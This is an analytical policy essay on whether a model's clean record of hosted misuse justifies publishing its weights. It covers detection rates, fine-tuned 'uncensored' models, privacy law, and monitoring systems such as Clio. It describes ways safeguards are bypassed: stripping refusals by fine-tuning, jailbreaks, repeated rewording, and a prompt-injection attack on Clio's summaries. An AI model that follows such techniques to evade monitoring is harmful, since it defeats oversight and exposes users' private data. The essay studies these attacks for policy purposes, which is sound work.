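A law requiring an "absence of misuse" would have to define misuse, and the definitions differ enough that the same model could pass under one and fail under another.

| What the law counts | Example | What could explain a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A user asks for a phishing campaign and the model refuses | Nobody tried, or the provider missed them |
| Successes | The model writes working malware | The safeguards held, or nobody tested them |
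| Harms | A criminal uses that malware to steal data | No harm occurred, or nobody traced it to the model |
| Severe incidents | The malware shuts down a region's hospitals | Such events are rare anyway |

Counting attempts at misuse against a developer would penalise it for having many users, some of whom are bound to ask for something harmful. But attempts are worth recording because they show how much the safeguards have been tested. If 500 people seriously tried to get help with an attack and none succeeded, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, as long as the attempts were independent. If nobody tried, the absence of successes is no evidence that the safeguards work.

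Harms matter most, but a provider often cannot see them in its own records. Google found that influence operations linked to several governments had asked its model Gemini for help with articles and other material, but it had not found that material in circulation. These cases would count under a law based on successful requests but not under one based on harms. The amount of harm that follows a successful request is also unpredictable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operations that used AI-generated content with very different results.

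Investigators sometimes detect an attack but can't tell which model the attackers used. Google discovered that criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped them, but did not believe the model was Gemini. The developer of the model they used may never learn of the case, which would then be missing from that model's record.

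A high severity threshold has the opposite problem, because almost every model would pass. Anthropic describes criminals who used its models and stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. Most people would call that serious, but it might not meet California's threshold for a catastrophe.

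A broad definition of an incident can also make a clean record worthless as evidence about publication. Suppose the law counted minor scams, so that 20% of both safe and dangerous models had an incident during a hosted year. A clean record would then leave Heron's risk unchanged at 10%. The definition should cover events that are more common with dangerous models than with safe ones.

The best basis for a rule is the cases where the model helped a user towards harm, provided the law lists the harms it covers and defines how much help counts. The provider can look for these cases in its logs without waiting for someone to be hurt. The regulator should examine severe incidents individually, because it may learn more from one of them than from any rate.

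### What large services find

A widely used model is unlikely to have a record with no misuse at all. OpenAI's February report described romance scams and several covert influence campaigns. In June, OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, one of which had posted claims that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. Anthropic reported misuse in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of AI agents.

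These reports show that misuse happens but not how often. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Nobody can calculate the rate of misuse from these reports or fairly compare companies without the total number of cases, the number of accounts examined and the detection rate.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and attackers may use different AI models at different stages. A criminal could use one model to translate a letter, another to build a website and a third to write the fraudulent offer. The first two providers might have nothing to report even if their monitoring worked perfectly.

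Anthropic's investigators found misuse of its smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one case involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That case was illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a model's outputs. Anthropic attributes this nearly clean record to safeguards that greatly reduce the strongest models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, and Anthropic had switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of June. These explanations all concern the hosted service, and none is a reason to think that the same models would be harmless without Anthropic's safeguards.

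### Why a rule of zero rewards a provider for not looking

A rule that requires zero recorded incidents would mostly select for bad monitoring. Suppose two providers each have ten customers who misuse a model. The first provider has a 5% chance of detecting each one, and the second has a 50% chance. The first then has about a 60% chance of detecting none of them and passing the rule, compared with about 0.1% for the second.

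Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. All of this costs money, and under a rule of zero, each additional investigator would also reduce the company's chance of being allowed to publish weights. A developer could improve its record without lying by raising the score at which a classifier alerts staff, banning suspicious accounts without finding out what their users had done, recording a success as an attempt, or leaving a difficult case open until after publication.

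Developers have reasons to look for misuse and disclose it. Customers and governments may trust a company more if it publishes its failures, and victims may expose the ones it hides. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish cases that embarrass them to some degree. But none of them currently needs a clean record to get permission for anything, so their openness now is weak evidence of how developers would behave if permission to release a model's weights depended on the number of misuse cases they reported.

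The simplest improvement is to judge the estimated total instead of the number found. If one provider finds 2 misusing accounts with a detection rate of 10%, and another finds 18 with a rate of 90%, both probably have about 20. Under a limit of five detected cases, the first provider would pass and the second would fail, whereas under a limit on the estimated total, both would get the same result. The law could also impose lighter penalties on a developer that finds, stops and promptly reports misuse, and reserve the harshest ones for concealment.

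This approach depends on knowing the detection rate, and someone other than the developer should measure it. An outside auditor can check how staff handled flagged accounts and whether they reclassified or postponed awkward cases. Random checks of unflagged accounts are much less useful for finding rare misuse. If the auditor examined 3,000 of these accounts and found no misuse, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be 100 misusing accounts in 100,000.

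Outside leads provide a second, rough estimate of how much misuse a provider detects. If intelligence partners bring it 20 cases and its own tools had already caught 5 of them, the estimated detection rate is 25%. The true rate is probably lower, because the cases outsiders notice tend to be conspicuous.

Seeded test cases measure detection more directly. Testers working for the regulator open ordinary-looking accounts and follow scripts for misuse, and the monitoring staff are not told which accounts are theirs. If the provider catches 120 of 200, its detection rate is about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. For Heron, a clean record would then mean an upper limit of 5 misusing accounts in 100,000. Seeding also discourages the provider from leaving cases out of its reports, because any case it omits could be one the regulator planted.

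The testers can only act out misuse they have thought of, and a provider may catch some kinds much more often than others. It might catch 60% of phishing campaigns but only 5% of biologists who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and it would catch no misuse in traffic it does not log. At a 5% detection rate, Heron's upper limit for biological misuse would be 60 accounts in 100,000, twelve times the limit for phishing. The developer should therefore have to report a separate detection rate for each harm the law names.

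## Why hosted use cannot reveal misuse by fine-tuning

Even a provider that caught every misusing account would learn nothing about misuse that cannot happen on its servers. Heron gives specialist-level help with dangerous laboratory work only after testers have fine-tuned it on virology papers. None of the 100,000 accounts in its hosted year could have done that, because the API accepted prompts and returned text but gave customers no way to change the weights. The argument has three steps:

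1. Some misuse requires a model whose weights someone has changed.
2. An ordinary API does not let customers change the weights.
3. That misuse therefore cannot appear in the API's logs, however good the monitoring.

Customers can carry out some kinds of misuse through prompts alone, even when the misuse seems to require fine-tuning. They can paste a virology paper into a prompt instead of training the model on it, or use a jailbreak to get past refusals that fine-tuning would remove. The record of hosted use therefore provides some evidence about this kind of misuse. But a prompt can hold only a small part of what a model could learn from thousands of papers, and the provider can patch a jailbreak once it finds one.

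*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found image models that users had trained to make deepfakes (realistic fake images) of particular people, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A general image model is unlikely to be able to reproduce that person's face, so unless the service accepts photographs as input, a customer of a hosted model could not make the deepfake, and the provider would have nothing to detect.

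Fine-tuning a model to cause harm also requires suitable data. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Centre for Future Generations, notes that in fields such as biosecurity the specialised datasets are often harder to obtain than the models. This lowers the chance that anyone will turn Heron into a dangerous model, and an assessor should include it in the starting estimate, but it does not make the API's logs more informative.

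### Why the risk stays at 10%

A clean record lowers the estimated risk only if dangerous models are less likely than safe ones to have a clean record. If the danger appears only after fine-tuning, both kinds are equally likely to have one. Suppose 70% of hosted models go a year without an incident, whether or not fine-tuning could make them dangerous. Of 1,000 models like Heron, 100 are dangerous and 70 of those have a clean record, as do 630 of the 900 safe ones. The risk for a model with a clean record is then 70/700, or 10%, the same as before hosting. Hosting Heron for five years, or for ten million accounts, would not change this estimate.

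Heron's 10% risk would probably include both misuse that requires fine-tuning and misuse of the model as shipped. Suppose the first accounts for 6 percentage points and the second for 4, and assume again that safe models always have a clean record. If perfect monitoring exposed every model that was dangerous as shipped, 60 dangerous models would still have a clean record, as would the 900 safe ones. The risk that a model with a clean record is dangerous would then be 60/960, or 6.3%. That is above the 4.8% at which publication becomes worthwhile, so no hosted record could justify publishing Heron. With a different split, a clean record could justify publication, but only if misuse that requires fine-tuning accounted for less than 4.5 of the 10 points.

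The two probabilities may not be exactly equal. A model that fine-tuning could make dangerous probably already knows more biology, so it might be slightly more likely to cause an incident while hosted. If 65% of dangerous models and 72% of safe ones went a year without an incident, the risk would fall to 9.1%. A developer that claims a larger fall should have to explain how incidents on the API relate to the danger after fine-tuning.

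### Blocked requests, absent attackers and altered versions

The API's safeguards also hide what the unmodified model can do. If a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the model, the provider learns that someone asked but not what the model would have answered. Suppose 500 people ask Heron for help with a pathogen and the classifier blocks 490 of the requests. The provider then has only ten replies to judge the model's ability by, and those probably answer the requests that looked most innocent. Other people never ask because they expect a ban. The developer could learn a lot by running the blocked prompts on a private copy without filters, but that evidence would come from a test and not from the API's clean record.

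People who plan misuse may avoid hosted models. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) finds that offenders on some dark web forums advise one another against cloud-based models because they fear surveillance and tracing, and that some forums ban members who try to use them. The foundation calls open-source systems these offenders' tool of choice. A hosted image model could therefore show no misuse either because its safeguards work or because the people most intent on abuse use other tools. Anthropic's and Google's reports show that other criminals do use hosted models, so the extent of this avoidance depends on the type of harm.

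The published model may also differ from the hosted model whose use was recorded, as Muse Spark Open did after extra safety training. Users then make further changes. Many run a compressed copy that fits on an ordinary computer, and compression can slightly alter a model's behaviour. The record of hosted use doesn't cover these retrained and compressed versions.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a substitute

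A developer could answer that some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and that records from those services supply the missing evidence. OpenAI launched such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. A provider can examine the training file, the finished model and everything the customer then does with it. If many customers submitted training files containing malware, or if ordinary business data repeatedly weakened a model's refusals, the provider could find out before publishing any weights.

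Records from a hosted fine-tuning service are much better evidence about modified models than prompts alone, and a developer that has them should have to report them. But a customer of such a service has far less freedom than someone who holds the weights.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider can screen the file and reject it | Anything the user can obtain |
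| Methods | Those the provider offers, on the models it chooses | Any, including editing the weights directly or merging two models |
| Identity | The provider has the customer's account and payment details | The user can be anonymous |
| Use of the trained model | Behind the provider's filters, until the provider ends it | Without filters, for as long as the user likes |

A hosted service can limit each fine-tuning method to a few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer complained that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) only for o4-mini. OpenAI had stronger models by then, but customers limited to this service could produce no evidence about how fine-tuning would affect those models.

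Good screening also means the provider learns less about what harmful training could achieve. If it rejects a file of virology papers, it learns that someone wanted to train on them, but not what the training would have done. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone tries to train Heron toward harm on such a service, a 20% chance that the job gets through the screening and a 50% chance that the provider recognises the result. If Heron can be made dangerous, the service then has only a 2% chance of revealing it, so a clean record would lower the estimated risk from 10% to 9.8%. Weaker screening would let the provider learn more, but only by letting customers make dangerous models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found such screening fallible, so a service with no recorded misuse may still have had some.

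This source of evidence is also shrinking. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI, one of the main providers, gave notice that it was restricting self-service fine-tuning. According to an email that a customer quotes in another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. A law that relied on records of hosted fine-tuning would therefore have to require developers to offer it.

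### What people have done with published models

Most evidence about real misuse of modified models comes from models whose weights are already public. Researchers can search the sites where people share models, but they find only what people post openly.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs looked for models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face by keyword, went through everything published by 15 prolific producers, and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 results. They counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. On GitHub, they found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. They classed 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve lawful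 or harmful purposes. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against a hand-labelled sample, so the figures are approximate.

A tool released in late 2025 reduced the work of removing a model's refusals to a single command. Producers made about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. A developer who published a model's weights in early 2025 could not have learned from hosted use how easy it would become to remove the model's refusals.

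In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derived from one another and from shared datasets. Starting from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, they used machine learning to infer which others were, and identified 11,598. They tested a random 84 of these, and all were uncensored. By the 3/n rule, up to about 3.6% of the 11,598, or some 400 models, could still be misclassified. The total is not comparable with 10a Labs' 3,471 because it includes compressed copies and models that never had safeguards.

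Lin and colleagues also looked for services built on these models. They found 52 web applications, 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. On those forums, experienced users taught newcomers to build substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. The researchers count erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, along with hacking and malware. Some of the role-play and storytelling may be legal, so the totals probably overstate the number of criminal services. The forum listings for hacking and malicious code are stronger evidence that criminals build on open models.

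For images, Hawkins and colleagues collected every model variant that users had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand and found about 2,000 made for deepfakes, 96% of them depicting women. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month when Black Forest Labs released its open image model Flux. By December, deepfakes accounted for 44% of new Flux variants of the most common type on Civitai. The timing suggests that Flux's release changed what people did, although the number of deepfake models was already growing.

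In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum, including some that offenders had trained on images of known victims. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that such totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. The foundation cannot see material that offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks, so the true number is probably higher.

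These studies are good evidence that people routinely change published models in ways an ordinary API would not allow, but not of how much harm follows. Downloads are an especially bad measure of harm because someone who downloads a deepfake model may make thousands of images or none. Hawkins and colleagues say the sites' data cannot show how many intimate images people have made. The most-downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards to remove.

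The supply of altered models is also an unreliable measure of their use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in uncensored models, and linked the climb in applications to software that made such models easier to install. A law that judged releases by downloads or copies would penalise popular models and could miss a rarely downloaded one that a competent criminal group was using.

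### The "proven in use" rule

Safety engineers have a rule for when past operation counts as evidence. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It normally requires designers to develop components by strict methods, but it sometimes allows an existing component that is "proven in use". Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces guidance on this exception from the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The conditions of the component's earlier use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ at all, the designer must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

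Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, explains the danger with an invented temperature sensor. A hundred sensors have run for a total of more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 such hours are enough to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Then the supplier changes some supporting chips, and a customer installs the sensor in a plant that gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. Earlier plants had reached those temperatures only occasionally, and had then shut down and restarted. In the new plant, the chips produce repeated errors that overflow a small area of memory, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. The temperatures were within the sensor's specification and the operating record was long enough, but it came from milder conditions.

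Ladkin argued that the standard's test for software, "sufficiently similar" use, was too loose. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) is stricter. The inputs expected in the new use must have occurred in the old one with the same relative frequency, and the hardware and pattern of demand must be identical. Even then, the software qualifies only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels. The IEC intends to include these requirements in a future revision of the standard, and the 61508 Association expects the next edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

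Publishing Heron's weights would change the conditions of use far more than moving a sensor to a hotter plant. Users could train the model on their own data as well as prompt it, people who had avoided the API could use it, and the API's filters would no longer apply. A fine-tuned copy would also be new software, and Ladkin does not apply the old record even to a repaired version of the sensor's program. Under the IEC's rule, Heron's year of hosted use could not count as proof that its weights were safe to publish.

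The comparison with IEC 61508 is limited because the standard is mainly about accidental failures, and a general-purpose AI model could never meet a requirement for identical inputs, even on the same API. A law on open weights should not copy that condition, but it could follow the standard's approach to a mismatch and require the developer to list each difference between hosted and open use and test the model under the new conditions.

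The rule also allows evidence from earlier use to count where conditions match. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for evidence that the two applications are "clearly comparable". A hospital that runs Heron unmodified, on the same kinds of questions that doctors asked through the API, comes close to meeting that condition, so it could reasonably rely on hosted data about how often the model makes dangerous mistakes.

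### What hosted data can still support

Hosted records are good evidence of demand for harmful uses. A provider can count how many people ask for phishing emails or help with a pathogen, and see how persistently they try after a refusal. If 400 accounts a month ask Heron for phishing campaigns and two ask about pathogens, the developer should expect attempted fraud to be common after the weights are published and should test for it, although the two pathogen accounts may matter more. These counts are minimums because they leave out everyone who avoided the API.

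The logs can also establish a minimum for the unmodified model's ability. If university virologists use Heron to plan lawful experiments and find its advice as good as a colleague's, an attacker with the weights could probably get advice at least that good, as long as the published version kept the same knowledge. Poor answers on the API would offer little reassurance, because fine-tuning might improve them.

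An incident on the API is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean record. Suppose 20% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones cause a serious incident during a hosted year, despite the filters. A clean year would lower the probability that Heron is dangerous from 10% to 8.2%, but an incident would raise it to 69%. A regulator could reasonably refuse publication because of a bad hosted record without accepting a clean one as enough to allow it.

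## Privacy limits on monitoring

A regulator can use a model's record from its time as a hosted service, good or bad, only if the provider has one. A law that relies on such records needs providers to do four things, and there is a limit on how far they can do each.

| Step | What the law would need | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Prompts, outputs and account data from every channel | Copies that run on a cloud partner's or a customer's servers |
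| Keep | Records of the whole hosted stage | 30-day deletion, zero-retention contracts, data-protection law |
| Read | Analysis across many requests, with people checking doubtful cases | Customers' encryption keys, bans on human review |
| Disclose | Evidence that a regulator can check | Communications law, limits on government searches |

### What providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and outputs in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If it approves a customer for "zero data retention" or a similar arrangement, it leaves that customer's content out of those logs. It still keeps images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material. A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, India or several other regions must have one of these exemptions, so the logs may be less complete for some countries than for others.

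Since June 2026, Anthropic has required data from its Fable and Mythos models to be kept for 30 days, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might reword a forbidden request several hundred times until one version gets past the safeguards. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the classifier results.

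Regulated companies objected to the 30-day data retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default. Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

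OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor chats that their staff cannot read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not what anyone wrote. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

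These systems may be good at stopping misuse, but they would give a regulator poor evidence. The provider can count alerts but can't tell how many were false, because only the customer can read the conversations. The customer may also be the one misusing the model.

Some records never reach the developer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider handles the data when a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service. A law that applied only to developers would not cover those records. A developer that installs a closed model on a customer's premises may also receive no telemetry unless the contract requires it.

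### What a gap in the logs does to the detection rate

Suppose Heron's developer logs 60% of its traffic, and its classifiers catch half of the misuse in those logs. If misusers split their activity between logged and unlogged channels in the same proportion as other users, the detection rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If they put 90% of their activity in unlogged channels, the detection rate falls to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If the developer then detected no misuse in a year with 100,000 accounts, the upper limit on the number of misusing accounts would be 10 in the first case and 60 in the second.

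Better classifiers would not help much. In the second case, even perfect ones would raise the detection rate only to 10%. The developer also cannot tell which case applies, because it can measure what share of its traffic it logs but not what share of the misuse occurs in the logged traffic.

The 90% figure is a stress test rather than a forecast. Customers need a provider's approval for zero retention, so an ordinary scammer would struggle to get it. But Anthropic has seen criminals use credentials stolen from businesses, and it lets some products built on Claude extend zero retention to their own customers. Even under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives. If these checks caught a tenth of the misuse in Heron's unlogged channels, the overall detection rate would be 14% instead of 5%.

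The difference has little effect on the decision to publish. If we assume, as before, a 50% chance that someone attempts the dangerous use during the year and an 80% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, a clean year lowers Heron's 10% risk to 8.9% with a 30% detection rate and to 9.8% with a 5% rate. Logging every request, with the same classifiers, would lower it to 8.2%. All three figures are far above the 4.8% at which publication becomes worthwhile.

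### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. A provider that logs chats to stop abuse can often rely on its "legitimate interests", as long as users' interests do not outweigh them. A law governing the release of model weights could provide a firmer basis, because the GDPR also permits processing needed to meet a legal obligation. But the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American release law would not provide this basis for logging European users' chats.

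Willing overstates the law in writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The regulation covers data about people, not trade secrets as such, and it allows storage on a lawful basis for a stated purpose and a limited time. Several of its other rules would still restrict a hosted record.

Purpose limitation forbids a company to use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Stopping abuse on an API and proving that a model is safe to publish are related purposes, but the second also serves the developer's commercial plans. A developer would be wise to tell users about both purposes from the start. The GDPR treats statistical use as compatible with suitable safeguards, so counts of misuse raise fewer difficulties than transcripts.

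Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs, so hosted records that are weak evidence of a danger are also harder to justify keeping under the law. Heron's developer would have to explain why it needs a year of everyone's chats to assess a danger that appears only after fine-tuning and that those chats cannot reveal. It would have a better argument for keeping evidence of fraud, which people can commit with the hosted model.

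Chats also often contain sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits companies from processing information about health, religion, politics or sex life unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A provider cannot know in advance which chats will contain such information, and a user who asks Heron about a friend's depression cannot consent on the friend's behalf.

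EU lawmakers could write only a limited exception for release evidence. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Although the directive aimed to fight serious crime and did not cover what people said, the court found it disproportionate, partly because it applied to everyone, including people with no link to any crime. A duty to keep the full text of everyone's chats would be more intrusive.

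### American limits on disclosure

American federal law restricts what providers disclose more than what they collect. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public to disclose the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include consent, emergencies and the protection of the provider's own rights. The act also restricts these companies from voluntarily giving the government individual customers' records, even when the records don't include the contents of communications. Investigators generally need a warrant based on probable cause to compel disclosure of contents. A regulator reviewing Heron would have no grounds for a warrant, because it doesn't suspect anyone in particular.

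It is unsettled whether the act protects conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote the act with email and rented computing in mind, whereas a chatbot's user writes to the company's own machine. The act's protection for remote computing also applies only if the provider may not use the contents for other purposes, so a company whose terms let it study chats might fall outside that protection.

A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for totals, or Congress could write an exception for release reviews. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would still apply. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before being punished for refusing. A release law should give providers that chance.

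Rewarding providers for searching their customers' chats might raise a constitutional question. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to conduct, because the government had encouraged the testing. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, and a court might also find misuse monitoring reasonable. But a provider that monitors chats to earn permission to publish a model's weights could no longer assume that its searches were purely private.

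### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In a copyright case, a legal duty to keep chats has already conflicted with a promise to delete them. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

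According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve user data covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI had promised to delete chats within 30 days of a user's request, and it called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein declined to reverse the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

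OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to store the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) also required it to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, attribute the European exclusion to privacy compliance.

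The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, and in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he thought three measures protected users well enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes the plaintiffs' later motion for sanctions, which accuses the company of deleting conversation logs. In November, the court had still not ruled on summary judgment.

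A court can therefore override a promise to delete chats, but it cannot recover chats that a provider never stored. A release law that made providers keep more data would also give other litigants, such as newspapers and divorcing spouses, more to demand. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by barring the use of release evidence in unrelated lawsuits.

The court's safeguards would suit a release review less well than a copyright case. If OpenAI held logs of 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. That is plenty to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. But if 500 of the 20 billion conversations involved serious misuse, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them.

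### Analysing chats without reading them

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises how people use Claude without requiring staff to read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that a model describes each conversation while leaving out private details, and software then groups similar descriptions. The system discards groups with too few accounts. A model summarises each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio put 94% in the right category.

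Clio can find misuse that can't be seen in any single chat. It exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. It can also help estimate how much misuse classifiers detect. Anthropic's classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for an extremely violent and sexual novel, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play. These are not true detection rates, because another model judged which groups were worrying.

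Clio is less private when Anthropic uses it for enforcement than when it produces public statistics, because Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behaviour and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also excludes customers with zero data retention. In a 2026 pilot, outside researchers studied samples of about 250,000 conversations each, but Anthropic included none from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

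Clio's privacy protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats that Clio would group with that person's chat. Hidden instructions in the planted chats made the summary reveal the person's illness in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic's outside audit had not identified any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider outsiders who plant chats and then read the published summaries. A release law that made such summaries public would give attackers the access they need for this method.

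Differential privacy adds random noise to published results, which gives a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the probability of a result. At a common setting, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. *Urania* (2025) builds this guarantee into a system similar to Clio, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google applied it to real requests for images. The guarantee protects an attacker's conversation as much as a patient's, so a regulator could learn that phishing requests had doubled, but not that one person had asked for help with a pathogen.

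Confidential computing addresses a different weakness, which is that users have to trust the provider not to look. It runs software in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot inspect, and the chip can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines this with differential privacy, so that the provider sees only anonymous totals. A regulator could in principle have its own misuse classifier run in such hardware and receive the counts, knowing that the provider had not altered the program. The counts would still leave out any misuse the classifier missed, and nobody could read a doubtful case to check it.

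### Reviewers, identity checks and statistics

A provider can also delete most chats quickly and let people read only those that its software flags. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained chat from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged chats, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. This protects most users' privacy, but any misuse the classifiers miss is deleted after a month. If Heron's developer learned of a new method of misuse at the end of the hosted year, it could search only the last month's unflagged chats, about 8% of the year's total. It should at least run its newest classifiers on each month's logs before deleting them.

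Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, and they help a provider connect activity across accounts. They do not reveal what users do with the model, and they fail when a criminal steals an account or buys access from a reseller. They also require the provider to store identity documents, which are a target for theft, and they exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

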